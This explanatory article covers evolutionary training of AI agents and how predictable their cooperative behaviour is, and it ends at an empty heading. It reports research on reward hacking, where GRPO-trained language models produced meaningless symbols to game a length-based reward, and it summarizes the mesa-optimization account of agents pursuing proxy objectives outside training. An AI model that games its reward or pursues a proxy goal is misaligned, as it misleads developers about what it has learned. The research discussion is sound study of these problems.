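# Evolutionary training of AI agents, the heuristics it produces, and how far their cooperation can be predicted

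## What are evolutionary training, heuristics and utility functions?

Evolutionary training builds AI agents (programs that take actions in some environment) by repeated selection. A developer starts with a collection of candidate agents, scores each on a task, and replaces the low scorers with altered copies of the high scorers. After many rounds, the collection may contain agents that do the task well, although nobody wrote down how to do it. The basic idea comes from biological evolution, and much of the theory about what such a process produces comes from biology and from game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose.

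An agent's *fitness* is the score that determines which agents are kept and reproduce. In animals, fitness is roughly the number of descendants. The developer of an artificial agent chooses what to score, such as games won, distance walked or points earned with a partner.

### The selection loop

A simple agent might play a two-player game repeatedly, choose to cooperate or defect in each round, and remember only the previous round. That round has four possible outcomes, so a table of five entries (an opening move and a reply to each outcome) determines everything the agent does. Each entry has two options, which makes 32 possible agents. A training run might draw twenty agents at random, have each play all the others, add up the points, make two copies of each of the ten best, and flip a few entries in the copies. The copies then play each other, and the loop repeats. Evolutionary training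 algorithms share this loop but differ in how they produce variants and how strictly they select. Many of them work on the numerical parameters of a neural network instead of a five-entry table.

Evolutionary training selects agents by their scores, regardless of how they choose their moves. An agent that looks up its replies in a table gets as many copies as one that works out the consequences of each move, if their total scores are equal. The method affects selection only when it changes the score, for instance when calculation takes time and the fitness measure penalises delay. A developer who knows an agent's fitness therefore knows how well it did, but may know very little about why.

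The table is a list of heuristics. A *heuristic* is a rule that maps a situation to an action without comparing the values of possible outcomes. The psychologist Gigerenzer (2021), in *Embodied Heuristics*, describes human and animal heuristics as innate or learned rules of thumb that allow swift action on scarce information. His usual example is a baseball player catching a ball. The biologist Richard Dawkins remarked that the player behaves as if he had solved a set of differential equations. Gigerenzer and Brighton (2009), in *Homo Heuristicus*, reply that there is no evidence that brains do this, and that experiments have found players relying on several simpler rules. One of these, the gaze heuristic, works when the ball is already high. The player looks at the ball, runs, and adjusts speed to keep the angle of gaze constant, which leads to the landing point without the player having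 to calculate where it is.

A *utility function* ranks outcomes, usually by giving each a number. An agent that uses one in the textbook way works out the possible outcomes of each available action and how likely they are. It then multiplies each outcome's utility by its probability, adds up the results for each action, and takes the action with the highest total. Suppose an agent's utility equals its points, and it can have either four points for certain or a coin toss for ten points or none. It takes the toss, because a half chance of ten points has an expected utility of five, which is more than four.

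### Fitness, reward, utility and as-if utility

Fitness is part of the training process and need not appear in the agent. Many agents also learn during their lifetimes by repeating actions that brought a *reward*, and that reward can differ from fitness. *Learning to Cooperate* (Dridi and Akçay, 2017) presents a mathematical model of animals in which the two differ. Individuals meet in pairs and play many rounds of a game in which cooperating lowers the player's payoff by *c* and raises the partner's by a larger amount *b*. These material payoffs determine how many offspring an individual has, but it learns from four inherited numbers instead. Each number corresponds to one way a round can turn out and acts as a reward or punishment. After every round, the individual adds the relevant number, scaled by a learning rate that shrinks as the game goes on, to a stored value for the action it has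 just taken. It tends to choose the action with the higher stored value. An individual with a high number for mutual cooperation and a negative one for exploiting its partner can therefore learn to cooperate, even though exploitation brings more material payoff.

Dridi and Akçay call these inherited numbers a utility function. Unlike the utility function in the coin-toss example, they are feedback that the individual receives after its move, and it never uses them to compare outcomes beforehand. An *explicit utility function* in the stricter sense is a ranking of outcomes that the agent represents internally and uses to choose its actions.

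An *as-if utility function* is one that an observer constructs to fit an agent's choices. Decision theorists have proved that such a function exists if the agent's preferences meet certain consistency conditions (it does not, say, prefer A to B, B to C and C to A). The proof does not show how the agent makes its choices. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Decision Theory*, the derived function need not represent what the agent actually desires, although inference to the best explanation seems to favour the view that it does. That inference looks weaker for an agent produced by repeated selection, whose choices may instead be consistent because agents with inconsistent ones scored badly and were eliminated. Dridi and Akçay note that natural selection leads animals, in the long run, to behave as if they maximised a suitably constructed fitness function, but that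 this offers little guidance on what, if anything, they maximise internally.

Whether the distinction matters depends partly on what decision theory is used for. According to Okasha (2015), in *On the Interpretation of Decision Theory*, philosophers typically treat utilities as psychologically real, while economists typically treat them as mere representations of preferences. He argues that the philosophers' reading is preferable for describing agents, but that the economists' reading is indispensable for telling agents how they ought to choose. Predicting an evolved agent is a descriptive task, so by Okasha's argument an as-if utility function, which only represents the agent's preferences, is not enough.

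### What makes a system an optimizer

The most widely used vocabulary for this in AI safety comes from *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019). The paper defines an optimizer as a system that internally searches through possibilities, such as outputs, plans or strategies, for those that score high on an objective function the system explicitly represents. Whether a system is an optimizer therefore depends on its internal structure, not on its inputs and outputs. The paper gives the example of a bottle cap, which keeps water in the bottle very reliably but is not an optimizer, because its designer did the searching and the cap runs no search.

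A training process is an optimizer in this sense, because it searches through possible agents for ones that score highly. Hubinger and colleagues call it the base optimizer and its criterion the base objective. If the agent it finds also runs a search, that agent is a *mesa-optimizer* (from a Greek word they translate as "below"), and the criterion it searches by is its mesa-objective. They also define the behavioural objective, the goal an observer would infer from perfect knowledge of the system's behaviour. Their paper is mainly about gradient descent, the standard way of training neural networks by many small corrections, but the terms also apply to evolutionary training, where the selection loop is the base optimizer and fitness is the base objective. An agent's explicit utility function, if it has one, is a mesa-objective. Its as-if utility is close to the behavioural objective.

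A utility function that fits a system's behaviour is, on its own, poor evidence that the system has a goal. With enough freedom in how we describe outcomes, we can find a utility function that fits any behaviour. Even a bottle cap has a behavioural objective in this sense, which is to behave exactly like a bottle cap.

Hubinger and colleagues use biological evolution to illustrate the scheme. Most organisms, such as plants, only carry out heuristics that evolution has already selected. Humans also pursue goals by searching for ways to reach them, and these goals differ from what evolution selects for, as when people decide not to have children. Hubinger and colleagues offer this as an evocative analogy and do not expect it to survive intense scrutiny. They also concede that it is unclear whether internal search is necessary or sufficient for a system to have a coherent objective, so their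 definition does not settle every case. Under that definition, though, the relevant facts are about the agent's internal workings, because fitness no longer influences what the agent does once training has ended.

### Alike in training, different outside it

Hubinger and colleagues imagine an agent that learns to navigate mazes and earns a point for reaching a door. All the doors in training are red, so an agent that searches for doors and an agent that searches for red things will both score perfectly. If the doors are then blue and the maze contains other objects that are red, the first agent will still go to the door, but the second will navigate competently to a red object instead.

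Both of those agents are optimizers with different objectives. A third agent might not optimize at all and only follow the rule "turn left". Suppose that a left turn at each fork happened to lead to the door in every training maze. This agent would then score the same as the other two. If the door were on the right, it would fail as well, but in a different way, by walking into a dead end. Someone who knows that an agent wants red objects can predict where it will go in a maze of any layout, and someone who knows the rule "turn left" can trace the agent's steps. Someone who knows only the training scores can't do either, because all three agents have the same scores.

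### The prisoner's dilemma

Most research on the evolution of cooperation uses very small games, especially the prisoner's dilemma, in which two players choose at the same time whether to cooperate or defect. In the usual version, the points are as follows, with the row player's score first.

| | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Player cooperates** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **Player defects** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

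Defecting earns more whatever the partner does. It earns 5 instead of 3 if the partner cooperates, and 1 instead of 0 if the partner defects. But if both players defect, each gets 1, whereas each would have got 3 if both had cooperated. A *social dilemma* is a game like this, in which each party gains by defecting but all do worse if all defect than if all cooperate.

A *Nash equilibrium* is a combination of strategies in which no player can gain by changing strategy alone. Mutual defection is a Nash equilibrium because a player who switches to cooperation lowers their payoff from 1 to 0. When both players cooperate, either one can raise their payoff from 3 to 5 by switching to defection, so mutual cooperation is not an equilibrium.

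Selection produces the same result without any reasoning by the players. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Evolutionary Game Theory* (2002) sets out the standard model, the replicator dynamics. Players in a large population meet at random, and each strategy's share of the next generation is its present share multiplied by its fitness and divided by the average fitness. If half the population cooperates and fitness is the points from the table, cooperators average 1.5 points, defectors 3, and the population 2.25. The cooperators' share falls from a half to a third, and one generation later to about 18 per cent. Average fitness also falls, from 2.25 to about 1.9 and then 1.5, even though selection favours the higher-scoring strategy in each generation.

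Repetition changes this, because a move can now depend on what the partner did earlier. In the *iterated prisoner's dilemma*, the best-known strategy is *tit for tat*: cooperate in the first round, then copy the partner's last move. Over five rounds, two tit-for-tat players earn 15 points each, and two unconditional defectors earn 5 each. When tit for tat meets a defector, it loses the first round and defects from then on, finishing with 4 points to the defector's 9. Tit for tat never outscores its partner, but it can still win in a population because it does so well with other tit-for-tat players. In these five-round games, it has the higher average score once it makes up more than one seventh of the players. A strategy's fitness therefore depends on the mix of strategies in the population.

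The idea of an *evolutionarily stable strategy* captures this dependence. It is a strategy that, once common, cannot be displaced by a rare alternative. John Maynard Smith and George Price published a definition in 1973, and according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Evolutionary Game Theory*, Maynard Smith gave Price the credit for the idea. Write E(a, b) for what strategy *a* earns against strategy *b*. Then *a* is evolutionarily stable if, for every alternative *b*, one of two things holds:

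- E(a, a) > E(b, a), so that a rare newcomer does worse against the residents than they do against each other; or
- E(a, a) = E(b, a) and E(a, b) > E(b, b), so that the newcomer ties with the residents but does worse than they do when it meets its own kind.

Every evolutionarily stable strategy forms a Nash equilibrium with itself, but some strategies that do so are not evolutionarily stable. For example, in a game where two players get 2 points each if both choose X and 1 each otherwise, a population that always chooses Y is in equilibrium, because a lone X-player also gets 1. But when two X-players meet, they get 2 each, so X spreads. Some games, such as rock-paper-scissors, have no evolutionarily stable strategy.

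Tit for tat fails the strict test. An unconditional cooperator among tit-for-tat players scores the same as they do in every pairing, so its numbers can drift upward. If they drift far enough, a defector can invade, earning 25 points against each unconditional cooperator over five rounds. Tit for tat is also vulnerable when everyone knows the length of the game. A player who copies tit for tat for four rounds and defects in the fifth earns 17 points against it, two more than tit for tat earns against itself. Modellers therefore often leave the end of the game uncertain, and some use a looser test that requires only that no rare newcomer score higher than the residents. Tit for tat passes that test if the players are likely enough to meet again, so whether a cooperative strategy counts as "stable" can depend on the definition used.

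### Why the difference matters for cooperation

Suppose an agent cooperated in every prisoner's dilemma of its training, and researchers have found inside it an explicit utility function equal to its own points plus 0.8 times its partner's. This function explains the cooperation. Against a cooperator, cooperating is worth 3 + 2.4 = 5.4 to the agent and defecting is worth 5. Against a defector, cooperating is worth 4 and defecting is worth 1.8. The function also covers games the agent has never played. In one such game, the agent has ten points and can pass any number of them to a partner, who receives double. For each point it passes, the agent loses 1 and gains 1.6 in utility, so it should pass all ten. Without the doubling, it would gain only 0.8 per point, so it should keep them all. An observer can predict both choices if the agent understands the new rules and applies its function to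 them. In games where the best move depends on the partner's, the observer would also have to know what the agent expects the partner to do.

If the same record of cooperation came from tit for tat, the observer could not predict behavior in this way, because the rule doesn't cover dividing ten points. A neural network that had learned something like tit for tat would still produce some output, but that output would depend on how the new situation resembled the old ones in the network's inputs, which the rule doesn't describe.

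In familiar situations, knowing an agent's heuristic can allow better predictions than knowing its utility function. Collins points out in *The power of heuristics* that a model of a ball-catcher as an optimizer predicts only that he will be where the ball lands, while the gaze heuristic also predicts his path, which is not a straight line. The same is true of tit for tat within its own game. If one of two tit-for-tat players defects by mistake, they then take turns defecting, each averaging 2.5 points a round instead of 3, until another mistake breaks the pattern. An observer who knows the rule can predict every move in this pattern, but one who assumes that both players are maximising their points would expect one of them to end it.

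## How do the main evolutionary training methods work?

A developer setting up a selection loop must decide what varies between candidates, what counts towards the score, and what the next generation inherits. Genetic algorithms, evolution strategies, population-based training and program evolution by language models differ on all three, and these differences limit which decision procedures each can produce.

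### Genetic algorithms

A *genetic algorithm* keeps a population of candidate solutions and makes new ones by selection, mutation and often crossover. The five-entry tables for the iterated prisoner's dilemma are typical candidates, and each can be written as a string of five letters, C for cooperate and D for defect. The first letter is the opening move. The other four are the replies to CC, CD, DC and DD, where the player's own last move comes first and the partner's second. Tit for tat is CCDCD.

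Selection determines which strings become parents. The simplest rule keeps the top half of the population. Tournament selection draws a few strings at random and takes the best. Roulette-wheel selection gives each string a chance of reproducing in proportion to its score. A rule that strongly favors high scorers quickly fills the population with copies of one good string, leaving little variety from which a better one could arise.

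Mutation flips each letter with a small probability, such as one in fifty. Flipping the first letter turns tit for tat into DCDCD, which still copies its partner but opens by defecting. When it meets an ordinary tit-for-tat player, the two take turns defecting, as two tit-for-tat players do after a mistake, so changing one letter can greatly affect the score.

Crossover combines two parents. For example, if the unconditional cooperator CCCCC and the string DDDCD both survive selection, the algorithm might cut each after the second letter and swap the ends, producing CCDCD and DDCCC. The first child is tit for tat, although neither parent plays anything like it. The second defects after mutual cooperation and cooperates after mutual defection, so selection will probably remove it soon.

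Many implementations also copy the best string unchanged into the next generation, so the best score never falls on a fixed task. In a game, the best score can still fall because a string's fitness depends on the rest of the population.

Crossover is harder to use on neural networks. Two networks can do the same job with their units in a different order, so a child that takes half its weights from each may do it badly. The genetic algorithms that researchers scaled up to large networks used mutation alone. *Evolution Strategies at Scale* (Qiu, Gan and colleagues, 2025) reports that they reached about four million parameters. A later attempt on part of a Transformer, the kind of network behind today's language models, covered about 9.5 million parameters and did worse than Adam, a standard gradient-based method.

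### Evolution strategies

*Evolution strategies* work on lists of numbers, usually the parameters of a neural network. The version in most recent work keeps a single agent and moves it a little in each round. The algorithm makes *N* copies of the agent, adds random noise to every parameter of every copy, and scores the copies. It then moves the original agent towards the noise that went with high scores and away from the noise that went with low ones:

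new θ = θ + α × (Z₁ε₁ + Z₂ε₂ + … + Z_Nε_N) / N

Here θ is the agent's list of parameters, and ε₁ to ε_N are random perturbations drawn from a bell curve centred on zero. The algorithm multiplies each perturbation by a noise scale σ before adding it to a copy of the agent. Each Z is a copy's standardised score, which is its score minus the average, divided by the standard deviation. The learning rate α sets the size of the step.

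In this example, an agent has two parameters, θ = (2, 1), and is trained with a noise scale of 0.1 and a learning rate of 0.08. The perturbations and scores below are invented.

| Copy | Perturbation | Parameters tested | Score | Standardised score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1.0, −0.5) | (2.10, 0.95) | 17 | 1.4 |
| 2 | (0.5, 1.5) | (2.05, 1.15) | 11 | 0.2 |
| 3 | (−1.5, 0.5) | (1.85, 1.05) | 9 | −0.2 |
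| 4 | (−0.5, −1.0) | (1.95, 0.90) | 3 | −1.4 |

The average score is 10 and the standard deviation is 5. For the first parameter, the weighted perturbations add up to 1.4 + 0.1 + 0.3 + 0.7 = 2.5. Dividing by four and multiplying by 0.08 gives 0.05. For the second parameter, the sum is −0.7 + 0.3 − 0.1 + 1.4 = 0.9, and the same calculation gives 0.018. The new agent is therefore (2.05, 1.018).

The algorithm never tested this agent. Its second parameter went up even though the best copy had a lower value than the original, because the worst copy had an even lower value. With so few copies, chance also has a large effect. These draws and scores would have moved the second parameter by 0.018 even if it had no influence on the score.

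Over many draws, the chance movements cancel out in the average. *Understanding Evolution Strategies for LLM Reasoning* (Ba, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) gives the standard result that, with raw scores, the rule on average follows the gradient (the direction of steepest increase) of a smoothed score, which is the mean score of all the slightly perturbed agents around the current one. An evolution strategy doesn't have to calculate this gradient. It only has to run the agents and score them. Ordinary neural network training uses backpropagation, which works backwards through the network to find how each parameter affected the result, and which takes a lot of memory. Because the score is smoothed, an evolution strategy also favours regions where most nearby agents do well over a narrow peak surrounded by agents that do badly.

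### Evolution strategies on large language models

Companies adapt a pretrained language model to particular tasks by *fine-tuning*, which changes its parameters further. They usually do this with reinforcement learning, in which the model writes answers, a checker or another model scores them, and a gradient step makes the words of high-scoring answers more likely. Two widely used algorithms are PPO and GRPO. GRPO compares several answers to the same question.

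Earlier evolution strategies needed populations of 10,000 or more for networks of a few million parameters at most, so few researchers expected them to work on models with billions. Qiu and colleagues used a population of 30 to fine-tune all the parameters of seven models with 0.5 to 8 billion parameters each. To save memory, their program stores only the random seed of each perturbation. It adds the noise layer by layer, scores the model, then regenerates the same noise to subtract it. Each perturbed model always chooses the most probable next word, so that differences in score come from the parameters and not from random word choice.

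The main test was Countdown, in which the model must combine given numbers into an expression that equals a target. From 100, 50, 6 and 3, for example, it can make 950 as 100 × (6 + 3) + 50. Averaged over the seven models, the evolution strategy raised accuracy by 36.4 percentage points, PPO by 17.9 and GRPO by about 21. The evolution strategy raised the smallest model's accuracy from 0.1 to 14.4 per cent, while reinforcement learning left it at 0.5 per cent or below. Qiu and colleagues gave every method the same number of training evaluations. They used the same settings for every evolutionary run but tuned the settings for each reinforcement learning run.

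They also report results on *reward hacking*, where a system earns a high score in a way its developer did not intend. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model to give short answers. The reward depended only on how close the answer's length was to that of the shortest correct answer, such as "Red" for "Name one primary color", and not on whether the answer was correct. Models trained with GRPO sometimes produced short strings of meaningless symbols unless the researchers added a strong enough penalty for moving away from the original model. Models trained with the evolution strategy did not do this in any run, even without such a penalty.

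Qiu and colleagues suggest that the smoothing is responsible. Parameters that produce cheating may score well, but nearby parameters usually don't, so the average score around them is low. This is plausible for fragile tricks like the meaningless symbols. But a trick that still works after small changes to the parameters would also raise the smoothed score, and the update rule would not remove it. The evidence comes from one model on one task, with four runs per setting, and the researchers say they still lack direct evidence for their explanation.

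### Replications and successors

The first independent test did not reproduce the large advantage over reinforcement learning. *Evolutionary Strategies lead to Catastrophic Forgetting in LLMs* (Abdi, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) used the same evolutionary code on two small models and four mathematics and reasoning tasks. GRPO scored higher in seven of eight comparisons, usually by no more than about four points. The table below shows the accuracies, in per cent, that both groups reported for these two models on Countdown. For the original experiments, it gives the better of two GRPO settings.

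| Model and method | Original (2025) | Replication (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-1.5B, evolution strategy | 37.3 | 53.0 |
| Qwen-2.5-1.5B, GRPO | 14.8 | 56.4 |
| Llama-3.2-1B, evolution strategy | 16.8 | 15.2 |
| Llama-3.2-1B, GRPO | 14.5 | 37.6 |

The evolution strategy did about as well as before on one model and better on the other. GRPO did far better on both, so much of the original gap probably reflects how well each team ran GRPO. Abdi and colleagues mention differences in implementation, settings and evaluation as possible reasons. Hoy, Wang and Pan (2026) got results closer to the original in *Matching Accuracy, Different Geometry*. They trained a 4-billion-parameter model on four tasks, and the evolution strategy beat GRPO on all of them by 1.5 to 5.2 points when it ran for 300 rounds.

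Researchers also disagree about what else the training changes. Abdi and colleagues tested their Countdown model on a common-sense benchmark throughout training. Its accuracy on the benchmark fell by roughly 10 per cent from its peak under the evolution strategy, and kept falling after Countdown performance had levelled off, but stayed stable under GRPO. Hoy and colleagues trained their model on the four tasks in sequence. Its score on a general knowledge test fell from 77.5 to 73.8 per cent with the evolution strategy and rose slightly with GRPO. The evolution strategy did better than GRPO on a test of following instructions.

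Both groups found that evolution strategies move the parameters much further than GRPO does, by a factor of about 90 to 100 in Hoy and colleagues' experiments. They attribute this to the same chance movement that affected the second parameter in the worked example. A language model has billions of parameters, and moving them in most directions has almost no effect on the training score. In those directions, the updates form a random walk. The squared distance from the starting point grows with the number of parameters and the number of rounds, and shrinks with larger populations. The measured changes fit this prediction closely.

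Ba and colleagues found changes about 40 times as large as GRPO's but dispute that these changes cause forgetting. When they reset the many small changes and kept only the larger ones, the models did about as well on the trained task. They argue that the earlier evidence of forgetting came from one model, a small training set and a single test of old abilities, and could reflect overfitting. They trained three models on school mathematics and tested them on five other tasks. Averaged over those tasks, single-answer accuracy changed by only −0.5 to +1.5 points. But they do not rule out losses when a model goes through many rounds of training on new tasks.

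The drift matters for predicting an agent's behaviour even when accuracy doesn't fall. Hoy and colleagues measured how much training on one task changed the model's answers on the others. In one case, training on mathematics shifted the answers on chemistry by 0.62 on their scale with the evolution strategy and by 0.01 with GRPO. The difference varied a lot between runs, but it suggests that fine-tuning an agent for one game with an evolution strategy may change its behaviour in situations that the training score didn't cover.

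Studies more consistently find that evolution strategies preserve variety in a model's answers. On a set of harder mathematics tests, Ba and colleagues found that GRPO raised single-attempt accuracy from 47.7 to 52.9 per cent, while the evolution strategy raised it only to 49.9. When a problem counted as solved if at least one of 32 attempts succeeded, the evolution strategy was slightly ahead, at 78.9 per cent against 78.0. Hayes, Meyerson and colleagues, several of whom worked on the original experiments, report the same pattern in models of up to 32 billion parameters in *Beyond the Best Guess* (2026). In their tests on school mathematics, the evolution strategy usually overtook reinforcement learning when the model had three or more attempts. Reinforcement learning concentrates on answers that already score well, so correct but unlikely answers become rarer.

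Other successors need less computation. A layer with 4,096 inputs and 4,096 outputs has almost 17 million weights, each of which normally needs its own random number. *Evolution Strategies at the Hyperscale* (2025) introduced EGGROLL, which builds the noise for such a layer from far fewer random numbers. In its simplest form, it multiplies two lists of 4,096 together, so it needs only 8,192. In *EGGROLL, Unrolled*, Kaya and Hashemi (2026) calculated that under a simplified model this shortcut adds less than 0.1 per cent to the sampling variance at that size. They also built a variant that evaluates each perturbation once instead of twice. Given the same computing time, this variant beat EGGROLL in eleven of fourteen experiments with models of up to 14 billion parameters, and it was never significantly worse.

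Evolution strategies can also use scores that gradient methods have difficulty using. *Fine-Tuning Language Models to Know What They Know* (2026) describes training in which the score depends on how a model's answer relates to its separate report about that answer. Backpropagation normally works on one example at a time, whereas an evolution strategy can score the whole pattern of behaviour. A developer could therefore score an agent on the outcome of a long game with several partners.

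### Population-based training

*Population-based training* adds a selection loop to ordinary gradient learning. *Multiple-Frequencies Population-Based Training* (Doulazmi, Lehuger and colleagues, 2025) describes the procedure for reinforcement learning. Each agent has its own network weights and its own hyperparameters, which are training settings such as the learning rate. The agents learn in parallel by gradient steps. After a fixed number of steps, the algorithm ranks them by fitness, replaces the bottom quarter with copies of the top quarter, and slightly changes the copies' hyperparameters. The agents in the middle carry on as before, and the cycle repeats.

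With eight agents, for example, the two worst would become copies of the two best. If one of the best had a learning rate of 0.0010, its copy might continue with 0.0012. The copy keeps the original's weights and therefore everything it has learned, whereas an animal's offspring do not inherit what their parent learned. The final agent may descend from several successful learners, and its settings will have changed during training.

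Selection can only be based on an agent's progress so far, which makes the method short-sighted. A lower learning rate often brings quick gains because the agent stops overshooting and refines the strategy it already has. Such agents rank highest in the next round of selection, and their copies spread. After a few cycles, the whole population may be refining the same mediocre strategy with learning rates too low to find a better one. Doulazmi and colleagues reduced this problem by dividing 32 agents into four groups. The fastest group went through selection after every million steps of experience, and the slowest after every 50 million. If an agent from a slower group outperforms one in a faster group, a copy of the better agent can replace the other. When a slower group copies an agent from a faster one, it copies only the weights, so that the short-sighted settings do not spread.

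Researchers have also found that copying good agents helps even when the hyperparameters stay the same. Reinforcement learning depends heavily on chance, and selection spreads the results of lucky runs. A strategy can therefore become common because one agent happened to discover it early, even if another strategy would have done better in the long run.

In the standard version, evolution changes how the agents learn, and gradient learning determines what they do. Some researchers also let evolution change the reward the agents learn from.

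### Program evolution by language model

In *genetic programming*, a relative of the genetic algorithm, the candidates are small programs and mutation swaps parts of their code at random. Most random changes to a long program break it, so *program evolution by language model* instead uses a language model to read the program and write a new version.

*PolicyEvolve* (Lv, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) applied this to a wrestling game in which two balls push each other around a circular arena. A ball that touches the edge loses. In each step, the program controlling a ball sets how hard it pushes and how far it turns. Pushing uses energy, which recovers slowly. A *global pool* stores the programs that have performed well. At first it contains only a program that acts at random.

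In each cycle, the language model receives a description of the game and writes a program. In later cycles, it also receives the three highest-rated programs in the global pool, explanations of how they work, and a summary of lessons from earlier attempts. If the new program crashes, the model gets the error message and repairs it. The program then plays against opponents from the global pool, and the system picks those with higher Elo ratings more often. As in chess, the winner of a game takes rating points from the loser. After the games, a language model reads the program and a log of the matches, lists the program's weaknesses and proposes improvements. The program goes into a temporary *local pool*, and the language model writes a revised version, which plays again. Once a version has a win rate above 60 per cent, it enters the global pool, and the system clears the local pool for the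 next cycle.

In one example, the first program's top priority was avoiding the edge. It then chased the opponent if it could see it, wandered if it could not, and stopped moving when its energy ran low. Its win rate against the random program was 0.47. One fault identified in the critique was its overreliance on fixed forces and angles. The revised version reached 0.55, which was still too low for the global pool. Lv and colleagues define the win rate as the average of 1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss. If the pool's 60 per cent threshold uses this formula, a program that never draws has to win 80 per cent of its games.

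After 20 rounds of improvement, the evolved program won every recorded match against the random program and three programs that language models had written with simpler prompting methods. Lv and colleagues did not compare it with a neural network trained on the game. They tested only one game, in which one side's gain is the other's loss, and left cooperative games for future work. Other researchers have since evolved programs for social dilemmas.

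The winning rules in such a system come from both the language model, which proposes programs, and selection, which determines which ones stay. The model was trained on a great deal of text about games and programming, and the first program already avoided the edge before any selection. Finding a rule in an evolved program is therefore weak evidence that selection favoured it over the alternatives.

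The opponents matter as much as the language model. Programs evolved against fixed opponents may learn to beat only those opponents. Li, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Static Evaluation*, evolved programs of 500 to 1,700 lines for a capture-the-flag game between teams of three. They added each new champion to the pool of opponents and gave more weight to the opponent that the champion did worst against. They also retested promising programs over more games, because scores from three games per opponent barely correlated with scores from 20 to 40. Against opponents not used in training, the better of their two versions won 62 per cent of its games, while two systems with fixed opponents won 34 and 31 per cent with the same language model.

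*Game-Theoretic Co-Evolution for LLM-Based Heuristic Discovery* (Ke, Li and colleagues, 2026) applies the same idea to puzzles such as packing items into as few bins as possible. One population of programs solves the puzzles while another generates them and scores well when the solvers do badly. In each round, the language model writes a new solver against the current mix of generators and a new generator against the current mix of solvers. The resulting solvers did better on unfamiliar puzzles than solvers from the same search with a fixed source of puzzles. In the packing task, evolution could change only the formula that rates the bins for each arriving item. The surrounding program always put the item in the highest-rated bin and never looked ahead.

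### How common these methods are

Gradient-based training remains the norm for large AI systems. In January 2026, Abdi and colleagues wrote that, apart from the new work on evolution strategies, all current methods of adapting language models after pretraining use gradients. Hayes and colleagues, who favour evolution strategies, call reinforcement learning with automatically checked answers the standard approach. *ESSAM* (2026), which presents another evolutionary method for language models, describes reinforcement learning as a key step in training the leading ones. These accounts agree, but they are researchers' descriptions, not a survey of companies. None of these papers presents a frontier model whose abilities come mainly from evolution. The models that Qiu and colleagues fine-tuned had already gained most of their knowledge through gradient descent.

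Population-based training is more established in practice. Doulazmi and colleagues call it popular among reinforcement learning practitioners, mostly for tuning hyperparameters. Program evolution has attracted much research since FunSearch, which used it to make mathematical discoveries, and AlphaEvolve, a later system of the same kind. But the language models that rewrite the programs are themselves trained by gradient descent.

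### Which decision procedures each method can reach

All four methods copy what scores well, whatever produced the score. They differ in what a candidate can contain.

| Method | What varies | What the developer scores | What passes on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Genetic algorithm | Entries in a table or string, sometimes network weights | Each candidate's results | Parts of one or two parents |
| Evolution strategy | All the weights of a network | Each perturbed copy's results | One network, moved towards the better copies |
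| Population-based training | Training settings | Each learner's performance so far | Learned weights and altered settings |
| Program evolution by language model | Code | Each program's results, often against other programs | Code, often with written notes on its faults |

A five-entry table cannot hold a model of the game or a ranking of outcomes, however long selection runs. But a neural network's weights can encode something like tit for tat, or a procedure that predicts and compares the results of several actions, and it is hard to tell which by looking at the weights. This is true whether an evolution strategy sets the weights directly or population-based training selects among networks trained by gradient descent.

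Code can also contain either kind of procedure, and a reader is much more likely to be able to tell them apart. The wrestling programs were lists of rules in order of priority. In the capture-the-flag experiments, Li and colleagues found programs that used lookahead search, which tries out possible moves in advance and compares the results. They report that the handwritten programs evolution started from did not do this. However, one of those programs already used beam search, a related method that explores several continuations at once, so the change may have been smaller than it sounds. A language model can write such a search in a single revision, whereas random changes to the code would need a long series of lucky steps, most of which would lower the score along the way.

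## What strategies does evolution produce when they can be read?

Strategies for the iterated prisoner's dilemma can be small enough to print in full, so readers can see how an evolved player chooses its moves instead of inferring it from scores. Researchers have evolved such players since the 1980s, as strings of letters, small finite-state machines, lists of weights and neural networks. Nearly all the players that can be read this way are heuristics, but the formats the researchers chose could represent little else.

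### Axelrod's strings of seventy letters

In *The Evolution of Strategies in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* (1987), the political scientist Robert Axelrod was, by his own account, the first to apply a genetic algorithm to a game. He had earlier run two prisoner's dilemma tournaments for programs that people submitted, and Anatol Rapoport's entry, tit for tat, won both. One of the losing programs built a statistical model of its partner on each move and chose whatever seemed best in the long run. Axelrod wanted to know whether selection, starting from random strategies, could find one as good as tit for tat.

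His candidate strategies chose each move based on the previous three rounds. Each round has four possible outcomes, so there are 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 possible histories, and a candidate had one letter for each, C (cooperate) or D (defect). Six more letters supplied an imaginary history for the opening moves. With 70 letters in all, there are 2⁷⁰ possible strings, or about 10²¹, which is far too many to test one by one.

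Each generation had twenty strings, and each string played 151 rounds against each of eight programs from the second tournament. Axelrod picked these eight because a program's results against them predicted its score against the whole field very well. A string with an average score got one mating, and a string one standard deviation above the average got two. He ran the algorithm forty times, for fifty generations each.

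Most runs ended with strategies much like tit for tat. Overall, the evolved strings made the same choice as tit for tat 95 per cent of the time, and the vast majority shared five replies:

| Last three rounds | Reply |
|---|---|
| Both cooperate in all three | Cooperate |
| Both cooperate twice, then the partner defects | Defect |
| The player defects alone, the partner defects alone, then both cooperate | Cooperate |
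| The partner defects alone, then both cooperate twice | Cooperate |
| Both defect in all three | Defect |

In eleven of the forty runs, the typical string did substantially better than tit for tat, scoring at least 450 points against 428. These strings defected on the first move, and sometimes on the second, then chose later moves based on how the partner reacted. They exploited one of the eight programs and returned to cooperation with most of the others. Axelrod doubted that they would do well in other environments. If the eight programs had also been subject to selection, the exploited one would have become rarer, reducing the strings' advantage.

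All forty runs had the same rules and opponents, so a developer who knew only the training set-up could not have predicted whether the evolved strategy would defect first. Axelrod's explanation is that a population can get stuck. When a string that plays like tit for tat mutates to open with a defection, it loses points unless it already has replies that make use of the partner's reaction. Selection therefore removes the mutation before those replies can develop.

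He also noticed that some letters hardly affected the score, because the histories they covered rarely came up. A population whose members all descended from a few ancestors could still share the same letters in these positions, but the letters differed from run to run. Selection has therefore barely tested what the strategy does in unusual situations.

In ten further runs, the strings played each other instead of the eight programs. Cooperation fell at first, because most partners were unresponsive and defecting against them scored highest. After ten or twenty generations, strings that returned cooperation began to spread, since they did very well with each other and lost little to defectors.

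### A tournament of 176 strategies

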